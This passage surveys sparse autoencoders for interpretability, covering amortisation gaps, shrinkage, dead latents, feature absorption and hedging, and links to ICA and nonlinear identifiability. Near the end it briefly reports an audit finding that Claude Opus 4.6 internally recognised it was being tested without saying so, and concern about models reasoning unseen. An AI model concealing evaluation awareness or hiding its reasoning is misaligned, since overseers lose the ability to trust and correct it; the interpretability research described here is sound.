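In statistics, amortised inference means using one trained function instead of a separate optimisation for every data point, and the amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step always has such a gap under the conditions in which compressed sensing guarantees recovery. The theorem requires more features than dimensions and at least two features that can be active together. The gap arises because the encoder's values before the nonlinear step can vary in only as many dimensions as the activation has, which is too few to recover every sparse combination of features.

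The theorem does not give the size of the gap. It also concerns all combinations of up to k features. If some pairs of features never occur together in text, an encoder may still do well on the combinations that do occur. O'Neill and colleagues discuss earlier results in which autoencoders recover codes under narrower assumptions.

They compared several encoders on artificial data, mostly with 16 sources, 8 measurements and 3 sources active at a time. More elaborate encoders recovered the codes substantially better with little extra computation. On activations from GPT-2, an encoder with additional layers also gave more interpretable latents than the standard one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder as an amortised solution to the sparse coding problem. Under that definition, the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible and well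 trained enough to return the best code for every activation.

Bricken and colleagues had already described their encoder as an amortised approximation, and they saw its weakness as partly an advantage. They had tried several classical methods and worried that these might be "too strong", because they could recover features that the model itself cannot recover from the same activation. The model's next layer of neurons applies a weighted sum and a simple nonlinearity, much as the encoder does. In the 120-degree example, a ReLU neuron in that layer could not recover the first feature exactly either.

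This argument is reasonable if the aim is to describe what the next layer uses. It is weaker for a researcher who wants to know what information an activation contains. A model also has many later layers, which can refine a reading in several steps. The GPT-2 result does not resolve this, since a latent can be easy to interpret without having any role in the model.

### The case for one pass

Sparse autoencoders replaced iterative solvers with a trained encoder mainly because of scale. For the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, one pass through the encoder takes about 38 million multiplications. A solver that needs 100 rounds, each with two matrix products of that size, takes about 7.5 billion. Even for a model with a single layer and only 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations and found that more data made the latents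 sharper and easier to interpret.

They expected larger models to be much harder. They estimated that an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron on a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model. But this was now an engineering problem of a kind AI companies had a lot of experience with.

Sparse autoencoders advanced quickly in 2024. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* described an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on activations from GPT-4. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used autoencoders with up to 34 million latents to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, for outside researchers, few of whom could have afforded to train them.

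Researchers also changed the reconstruction task. A transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts its output, so its latents describe the layer's computation instead of its activations. A crosscoder uses one set of latents for several layers or models. Matryoshka autoencoders use nested dictionaries, in which the first few hundred latents must reconstruct the input tolerably well without the rest. This makes broad features less likely to split into narrow ones.

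### Solvers return

Once dictionaries had become large, researchers could reintroduce a solver without repeating the whole training. In 2024, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind kept a trained decoder and replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a 2008 algorithm related to matching pursuit. This improves the codes, but the dictionary was still learned with a one-pass encoder.

Valérie Costa and colleagues (2025) went further and used matching pursuit as the encoder during training, so the encoder selects each latent based on those it has already selected. The drawback is that the steps must run one after another, so an input with 40 active latents needs 40 steps.

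Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which Patrick Leask and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds a dictionary without gradient training. It uses matching pursuit to try to reconstruct each activation in a stream from the current dictionary. If the error exceeds a set threshold, it adds the activation to the dictionary as a new atom. For example, if the dictionary has two perpendicular atoms and each code can use only one, an activation halfway between them would have half its squared length unexplained and would probably be added. Leask and colleagues built such dictionaries in about 1% of the time an autoencoder takes, and applied the method to a model with 405 billion parameters. However, because each atom is an actual activation, it may be a mixture of features.

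Researchers have also returned to K-SVD. *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (2025), from Stanford, applies an optimised version, Double-Batch K-SVD, to image models. Also in 2025, Romeo Valentin and colleagues used the algorithm on Gemma 2 2B and got scores comparable to those of sparse autoencoders on standard benchmarks. In a post on the method, the Stanford AI Lab links its use in new fields to large datasets and high-dimensional activations, and links the quality of its solutions to the incoherence of the dictionary.

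The benchmark result weakens the case against the one-pass encoder, because an entirely different optimiser did about as well. It also weakens the argument from scale, since a classical algorithm worked on a language model. The result is hard to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, where a solver recovered dictionaries that an autoencoder missed. The benchmarks may be too coarse to detect the difference, or real activations may break the assumptions that made the solver succeed.

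### Shrinkage

Statisticians knew about shrinkage from the lasso, a regression method Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996 that uses the same penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. By the 2000s they had several remedies, including refitting the nonzero coefficients without a penalty and using penalties that level off for large values.

In a sparse autoencoder with λ = 0.4 and perpendicular atoms, every active latent comes out 0.2 too small. That is a tenth of the value for a latent that should be 2, but two thirds for one that should be 0.3. Longer decoder columns would compensate, but training holds them at length one. A better encoder would not help either, because the shrunken values minimise the objective.

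Benjamin Wright and Sharkey described the problem in early 2024 as "feature suppression". Within months, new designs had largely removed it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced gated autoencoders, in which one part of the encoder determines whether a latent is active and another sets its strength. The penalty applies only to the first part. Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for the same quality of reconstruction. The same group's JumpReLU design sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold and keeps its full value above it. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest latents and use no penalty.

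The table applies the last step of three designs to latents that should be 2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Design | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with λ = 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

Signal processing researchers have long called the functions in the first two rows soft and hard thresholding. JumpReLU resembles hard thresholding, but it came from 2019 work on protecting image classifiers against manipulated inputs. OpenAI took TopK from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced in 2013 and derived from an iterative thresholding algorithm for sparse coding.

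Makhzani and Frey also proved when a single pass selects the right atoms. Suppose k atoms are active, the encoder uses the decoder's weights, and μ is the coherence. Interference can lower the reading of an active atom by at most (k − 1)μ times the largest strength, and can raise the reading of an inactive one to at most kμ times that strength. The k largest readings are therefore the right ones if

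(2k − 1)μ < smallest strength / largest strength

When all strengths are equal, this is the classical coherence condition, which guarantees recovery of at most 26 active atoms for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. If the strongest atom is ten times as strong as the weakest, the limit for a single pass falls to three. The limit for orthogonal matching pursuit stays at 26 because the algorithm subtracts the strong atoms before it selects the weak ones. Features in a language model vary widely in strength, so a single pass is most likely to make errors on the weak ones. However, this bound, like the classical one, describes the worst case.

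### Dead latents

Dictionary learning also tends to leave some atoms unused. When too few signals use an atom, K-SVD replaces it with the signal that the dictionary represents worst, rescaled to length one.

An autoencoder is more prone to the problem. A solver computes each code afresh, so an unused atom can return to use as soon as the other atoms change. In an autoencoder, a latent also depends on its own encoder weights. Interpretability researchers call a latent dead when its value is zero on every input, because the gradient for those weights is then zero too and training cannot reactivate it.

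Bricken and colleagues used a remedy similar to K-SVD's. At four points in training, they identified dead latents, those that had not been active in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the reconstruction error on 819,200 inputs and, for each dead latent, drew one input with probability proportional to the square of its error. They rescaled this input to length one and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They gave the encoder the same direction at a fifth of the usual length, so that the revived latent would respond only weakly at first and disturb the others little.

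Drawing inputs at random helps when many latents are dead at once, because K-SVD's rule would assign all of them the same signal, the one reconstructed worst. Bricken and colleagues suggest a connection between resampling and the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks train well because they contain many small ones with lucky starting weights. They do not mention K-SVD, so it is safest to say only that the two methods are similar. Resampling gave more interpretable latents and lower error, but it also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training fail.

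Some latents rarely activated. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that were each active on roughly one token in ten million. They could interpret almost none of them and considered the cluster an artefact of training. Nanda found no dead latents in his replication, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, and 95% of them were active together on one input.

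Dead latents became a bigger problem as autoencoders grew. Of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million were alive. OpenAI found that up to 90% could die without countermeasures. It initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and added a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which gives the dead latents a gradient again. In OpenAI's autoencoder with 16 million latents, about 7% were dead at the end of training. Like K-SVD's replacement step, the second loss is meant to direct idle atoms towards whatever the dictionary represents badly, but it works continuously.

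### Standing in late 2026

Sparse autoencoders are no longer as central to interpretability as they were in 2024. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could test on current models. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet could tell it was being evaluated, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

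Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main agenda was historically to decompose models into interpretable components, but that its priorities "have shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now favours work that can help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include a growing need to investigate cases of misbehaviour and a concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change concerns the whole programme to which sparse autoencoders belonged, rather than the method itself.

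Some newer tools do not use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the autoencoder but replaces the sparse code with a passage of text. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a single linear map to read concepts from a layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined it in October in *Circuits Updates*.

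A more basic challenge is that a dictionary may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Many neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, each seemed to have several unrelated meanings. Cammarata blames design faults and weak tools, and reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a related case for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describing the neurons as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, they found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised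 its loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters also cautions that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs.

Bricken and colleagues trained their 2023 autoencoder on a layer of neurons, so if Goodfire's researchers are right, better tools for studying neurons might have solved the problem it addressed. The residual stream's coordinates, unlike neurons, have no nonlinearity of their own to give them individual meanings, and every layer writes to the stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects well-trained models at or near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On that view, an overcomplete dictionary is still useful in the residual stream, where Cunningham and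 colleagues made their main comparison.

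## The assumption that features are independent

ICA looks for components that are as independent as possible, and the sparse coding objective gives the most probable code only if the coefficients are independent. But real components often depend on each other. For example, one brain area can take part in several activities, and any token that activates a feature for labradors should also activate one for dogs. Brain researchers argued over whether ICA needs the independence assumption. For SAEs, experiments have shown which kinds of dependence are harmful.

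### The dispute over brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. In the usual ICA model of a scan, each source is a map of the brain, and its column of the mixing matrix gives the map's strength at each moment. The samples are voxels, so independence depends on how the maps overlap. If two activities each involve 500 of 10,000 voxels, their maps are independent when exactly 5% of the first activity's voxels, or 25, also belong to the second. Nothing in the brain guarantees this overlap. Researchers had defended ICA by pointing out that small, separate regions are close to independent, because even with no overlap the count is off by only 25 voxels.

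Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that ICA succeeded because of sparsity. They first reanalysed scans of people looking at faces, houses, cats and five other kinds of picture. These categories produce heavily overlapping patterns in one part of the visual system. On the original scans, ICA found only one component related to the task, and it did not distinguish the categories. They then joined all the blocks of each category into a separate series and ran ICA on each series. Matching the resulting maps between two halves of the data identified the category with 82% accuracy for FastICA and 89% for Infomax, compared with 96% in the original analysis, which did not use ICA. Without the voxels that responded most strongly to the two categories being compared, the figures were 73%, 80% and 94%.

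These results show that ICA can recover fine spatial detail. They provide less evidence about dependence, because the regrouping relied on the category labels and ICA did not need to separate the categories.

Daubechies and colleagues tested dependence directly by simulating two maps on a 100 × 100 grid, each with a rectangular active region. Values were around 2 inside the rectangle and around −1 outside. The rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid and overlapped on 3% of it, which made the maps exactly independent (0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03). When the active values had a narrow spread, both algorithms failed to separate the maps. Moving one rectangle so that the two no longer overlapped made the maps dependent, and both algorithms then succeeded. With rectangles covering only 4% and 5% of the grid, both succeeded regardless of the overlap.

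An experiment on three people also suggested that ICA's success depends more on sparsity than on independence. The participants watched two flashing checkerboard wedges, each spanning 120 degrees of a disk. The wedges are independent within the disk when they overlap by 40 degrees, because each then covers the same fraction of the other (40/120) as of the whole disk (120/360). ICA did hardly any better at this overlap than at others, but it usually did better when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the whole. Daubechies and colleagues recommended methods that look for sparse maps directly, including the absolute-value penalty that Olshausen and Field had used.

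Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the simulations in which ICA failed had violated a different assumption. An ICA source is the whole map, including the background. When the active region was a medium or large rectangle, the map's values had two peaks, one for the background and one for the active region, and an excess kurtosis close to the Gaussian value of zero. The version of FastICA in the simulations relied on kurtosis, which provided almost no information for separating such sources. Infomax was also a poor fit because it assumed a single peak with heavy tails.

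To isolate this effect, Calhoun and colleagues kept the sources independent in every test and varied only the size of the active region. They also tested ICA-EBM, which adapts to many shapes of distribution. The table gives the average separation error. A perfect result is 0, and they counted anything below 0.1 as good.

| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax | ICA-EBM |
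|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ICA-EBM separated the sources in all four cases. FastICA and Infomax did best with the very large region, where sparsity was almost at its lowest by the definition Daubechies and colleagues first used.

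That last result weakens the sparsity argument less than it seems to. Given the distributions in the simulation, kurtosis peaks when the active region fills about 95% of the map. ICA subtracts the average first, which leaves most points near zero and the few background points far below it. Most people would call such a map sparse. Calhoun and colleagues themselves point out that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

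Calhoun and colleagues showed that the failures came from a mismatch between the algorithms and the shape of the sources' distributions, and that a better-matched algorithm can separate independent sources that are not sparse. Daubechies and colleagues showed that the standard algorithms can separate dependent sources, so a good separation is not evidence of independence. Calhoun and colleagues accepted this, saying that ICA researchers already knew it. They did not reanalyse the checkerboard scans, so the evidence from real brains did not change. Both groups' results fit the view that FastICA and Infomax select for heavy tails, which sparse sources usually have but independence does not guarantee. The heavy-tailed components that Liu and Han found in language models therefore need not be independent.

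### Dependence that ICA leaves in images

Researchers can test the assumption more directly on photographs by measuring how much dependence remains after ICA. In 2006 Matthias Bethge compared ICA with simpler transforms, such as PCA, that only remove correlations. On image patches of up to 16 × 16 pixels, ICA's extra reduction in dependence was always below 2%. In 2009 Jan Eichhorn, Fabian Sinz and Bethge confirmed with three measures that ICA's advantage was small. The edge filters that had made ICA and sparse coding famous as models of vision therefore do little to reduce dependence, even though that goal was supposed to explain them.

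Much of the remaining dependence comes from contrast. Many filters respond strongly to a patch with strong contrast, and hardly any do to a patch of clear sky. Suppose the outputs of two filters are either both ±1 or both ±3, with signs that vary independently. Their correlation is zero, but if one is 3, the other must be 3 or −3. Eichhorn and colleagues found that a simple distribution, the same in every direction, fitted whitened image patches better than the ICA model did. ICA cannot find preferred directions in data with such a distribution, just as it cannot in Gaussian data, but here the components are also dependent.

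Independent subspace analysis allows some of this dependence. It sorts the components into small groups and requires independence only between groups. For a group of two, it uses the joint strength √(s₁² + s₂²), regardless of how that strength is divided between the two components. In 2000 Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied the method to natural images with groups of four. The filters in each group had similar positions and orientations but different phases, so the group's strength changed little when an edge moved slightly. Complex cells in the visual cortex behave similarly. However, the researcher has to choose the group size in advance, and contrast still makes the groups dependent on one another.

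### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

An SAE's sparsity penalty adds up one term per latent, as if the latents were independent, though the loss does not measure independence. Each latent's penalty is the same whether or not related latents are active. TopK autoencoders also count each active latent separately. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) describes an exception, a design whose loss penalizes correlations between components but not other kinds of dependence.

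An SAE does not need independent features, even though it penalizes each feature separately. Dorrell shows that features can be stable parts of an optimal dictionary under a weaker condition, which is that while any one feature is off, the others must still reach the extremes of their range. Two features that usually occur together can meet this condition if each sometimes occurs alone and both are sometimes off. "Mammal" and "fish", which never occur together, can also meet it. The condition fails when one feature implies another, as "labrador" implies "dog".

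### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described what SAEs do with such hierarchies. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as perpendicular directions. The token "sun" activates only the first and "snake" activates both, each with strength 1. The table compares an SAE that keeps the two features separate with one that merges them in the "snake" latent.

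| | "Starts with S" latent | "Snake" latent | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: "sun" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate: "snake" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed: "sun" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed: "snake" | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

As with "dog" and "labrador", absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without making reconstruction worse. It also means that the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "snake". For this, the latent's encoder needs the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for "sun", at (1, 0), and 0 for "snake", at (1, 1). The decoder direction is still (1, 0), which matches the true feature exactly, so a researcher who checks only the decoder direction and the latent's strongest examples will find nothing wrong.

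Training also favours full absorption over partial absorption. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent absorbs more of the general feature. For "snake", the penalty is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 when half the general feature has been absorbed and 1.41 when all of it has. Training a TopK autoencoder similarly favours full absorption, because this frees one of the k places for something else.

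Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data. They used four perpendicular features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, without changing how often either was active. The SAE absorbed the common feature into the rare one's latent and still recovered the other two perfectly. Since only the dependence had changed, the rarity of the features cannot explain the failure.

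They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in a public SAE for the model's third layer seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". Another latent, specific to "short", activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting this latent to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the latent before setting it to zero.

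Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent has a clearly dominant effect. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents absorb the feature. Absorption matters most for anyone using a latent as an alarm, because a "deception" latent affected by it would miss some cases without any sign that it had.

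Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which a general direction replaces specific ones. Suppose k kinds of fruit are active at once, each represented by a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length α. With a penalty of λ per active latent, k specific latents cost λk. A single "fruit" latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The general latent is therefore the cheaper choice when

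λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active fruits and 1.33 for four. The formula matched all 30 settings of a simulation, but the simulation compared the same two quantities as the formula, so the match mostly checks the arithmetic. TopK autoencoders trained on artificial data are better evidence, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Whether an SAE loses the general feature or the specific ones therefore depends on how strong the penalty is and how many related features are active together.

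### Hedging

Dependence between features can also make an SAE's latents mix them when it has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly. When the second occurred only with the first, the latent learned the first plus about a quarter as much of the second. When the two were negatively correlated, it learned the first minus some of the second.

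The cause is the squared reconstruction error. In one of their cases, the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on 10%, and the second never occurs alone. A latent that points along the first feature misses the second whenever it occurs, so the average error is 0.1. Turning the latent 17 degrees towards the second feature adds a small error on the 30% but greatly reduces the error on the 10%, and the average falls to 0.07. This is the direction PCA would choose if it did not subtract the mean. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help in this case, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs as the pure one. It can help when the features are only positively correlated, since a mixed latent then also responds to the second feature on its own.

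With two latents, the SAE recovered both features as long as they were merely correlated, as Dorrell's condition suggests. But even the largest SAEs seem to have fewer latents than a language model has features. To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and, for comparison, trained a copy without the added latents. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and was still present at 65,536.

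In one case, a single added latent came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets. It had apparently represented part of the stylesheet feature before the new latent was added.

Absorption gets worse as an SAE grows, while hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so no choice of size avoids both.

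### The geometry each encoder presumes

Calhoun and colleagues had traced ICA's failures to data whose shape differed from what the algorithm assumes. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about SAE encoders, though they reason from the encoder's equations and not from the fMRI dispute. For each type of encoder, they examine which inputs can activate a latent, and therefore how concepts must be arranged for one latent to match one concept.

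A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts form clusters around 1, 2 and 3 on a line, no such latent can respond to the middle cluster alone. A TopK latent is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest. The region where it is active can therefore have a more flexible shape, but it depends mainly on the input's direction, not its length. TopK also gives every input the same number of active latents, as if all concepts had the same number of dimensions.

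Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached a perfect F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate. They scored below about 0.5 on a cluster that a flat boundary could not separate. A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, whereas the other designs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

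Hindupur and colleagues' own design, SpaDE, gives each latent a location in activation space and activates the latents closest to the input. The activations must add up to one, which makes the latents dependent, since a rise in one forces a fall in others. SpaDE scored 1.0 on both kinds of cluster, and on an image model its best latents matched single classes more closely than those of the other designs. However, the experiments concentrated on concepts that exclude one another, such as the classes of an image, which suits latents that compete. Features that have to be active together, such as "dog" and "labrador", are a harder test. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised.

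### Remedies and their effects

Statisticians had already developed penalties that account for related components. The group lasso penalizes the coefficients in a group together, much as independent subspace analysis measures a group's joint strength. Hierarchical sparse coding builds a tree of features into the penalty. Chanin and colleagues suggested both penalties in 2024 as possible fixes for absorption. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data for testing such fixes, with features that can be correlated or arranged in trees.

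Jin and colleagues' method has the same mathematical form as the group lasso, although they derive it from a geometric inequality. For pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, it squares each latent's values across a batch of tokens, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose a batch has 95 S words like "sun" and 5 occurrences of "snake". The ordinary penalty is 105 with separate latents and about 102 with absorption, so it favours absorption. The new penalty is √100 + √5 ≈ 12.2 with separate latents and √95 + √10 ≈ 12.9 with absorption, so it favours separate latents.

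The reversal depends on the specific feature being the rarer case. In this example, separate latents have the lower penalty only while "snake" makes up less than half of the S words. Even when it makes up 5 in 100, the penalty is lowest when a little under a fifth of the S feature has moved to the "snake" latent, so some absorption should remain. Jin and colleagues give a condition under which their penalty discourages further absorption, and report that it held for 88% of the absorbing pairs in their SAEs. They also report less absorption and splitting with no loss in reconstruction.

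Matryoshka autoencoders, whose nested dictionaries must each reconstruct the input, have the clearest measured effect. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares them with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents. Both autoencoders were trained on Gemma 2 2B and had 65,536 latents, with about 40 active per token. The Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate on first letters of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

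The smallest nested dictionary contains only the general latents, so a "starts with S" latent that failed to fire on "snake" would raise that dictionary's error. But hedging is worst in small dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues showed that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it.

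They therefore gave each nested dictionary an adjustable weight in the loss. In a simulation with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the errors nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, they set each dictionary's weight to about three quarters of the weight of the next larger dictionary. This gave better results than either a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted perturbation. Higher weights did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, a result they could not explain. They also found cases where no single weight cancels the errors for every feature, and suggested learning a separate weight for each latent.

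## The assumption that features mix linearly

ICA can separate some dependent sources, but it relies heavily on the assumption that each measurement is a weighted sum of the sources. If the mixing can take any form, independence is not enough to identify the sources, no matter how much data there is. Interpretability researchers make a similar assumption in the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent properties as directions in activation space.

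### Independent components that are still mixtures

Suppose two independent voices, s₁ and s₂, each take values spread evenly between 0 and 1. One microphone records s₁ + s₂ and the other records only s₂. If an engineer wrongly proposes the first recording as a source, linear ICA rules it out because no other weighted sum of the recordings is independent of it.

A nonlinear function of the two recordings can be independent of the first recording, which is the sum of the voices. One such function is the rank of the second recording, s₂, among the values it can take for a given sum. When the sum is 0.5, s₂ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a value of 0.2 is 40% of the way up and has rank 0.4. When the sum is 1.5, s₂ lies between 0.5 and 1, and a value of 0.7 has rank 0.4. The rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the sum is, so the two are independent. Together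 they determine both recordings, but each depends on both voices.

The construction works for any two recordings, however they were mixed. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) traces it to work by Georges Darmois in the 1950s. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing is unrestricted. They published a fuller version in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes that if independence were the only requirement, any recording could count as a source, which is absurd. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) adds that the construction gives independent components even when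 the true sources are dependent.

Linear ICA relies on the sources being non-Gaussian, but this is not enough to identify them when the mixing is nonlinear. A nonlinear function can turn each source into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and convert the results back to the original distributions. For example, suppose two independent sources are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.9 and 0.5. The matching Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation makes both 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. The new components have exactly the same joint distribution as the true sources. Other angles also give false answers, except for multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap or flip the sources.

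### Restricted mixing and extra information

One solution is to restrict the mixing. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), Hyvärinen and Pajunen could identify two sources, up to a rotation, if the mixing preserved angles. *Source separation in post-nonlinear mixtures* (Taleb and Jutten, 1999) studies a more practical case, in which each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices and then distorts the total in its own way, like an amplifier that compresses loud sounds. If the distortion is invertible, the engineer needs to find only one correcting curve per microphone, in addition to the usual unmixing weights. A layer of neurons also computes a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity, but ReLU is not invertible because it sends all negative values to zero.

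Gresele and colleagues restrict the mixing differently, requiring small changes in different sources to move the recordings in perpendicular directions. They show that this excludes many of the false answers.

The other solution is to use extra information. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used sources whose distributions change over time. They cut the recording into segments and trained a network to recognise which segment each data point came from. The network's last step was a linear classifier.

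If the sources are Gaussian with mean zero and variances that differ between segments, the log of the probability ratio between two segments is a weighted sum of s₁² and s₂², plus a constant. An ideal classifier has to reproduce these ratios, so its last hidden layer must contain s₁² and s₂² up to a linear mixture. Linear ICA can then separate them. The proof requires the variances of different sources to change in sufficiently different ways.

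Class labels can replace the segments. Hyvärinen and colleagues also list image descriptions and a video's sound as possible extra information. The hidden sources must be independent once this information is known, and their distributions must vary enough with it. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) used the same idea to give the first rigorous proof that a variational autoencoder can recover the original hidden variables.

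### Disentanglement

A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a few random numbers, usually with independent Gaussian distributions, and uses a nonlinear decoder to rebuild the input. In the 2010s, researchers hoped that such networks would learn disentangled representations, in which each number varies with one factor, such as an object's size or position. Most methods added a penalty that pushed the numbers towards independence.

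Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning disentangled representations without supervision is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data. For any set of independent hidden variables, there are infinitely many other sets that have the same distribution and generate the same data, but whose variables each depend on all the original ones. They connected this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen's.

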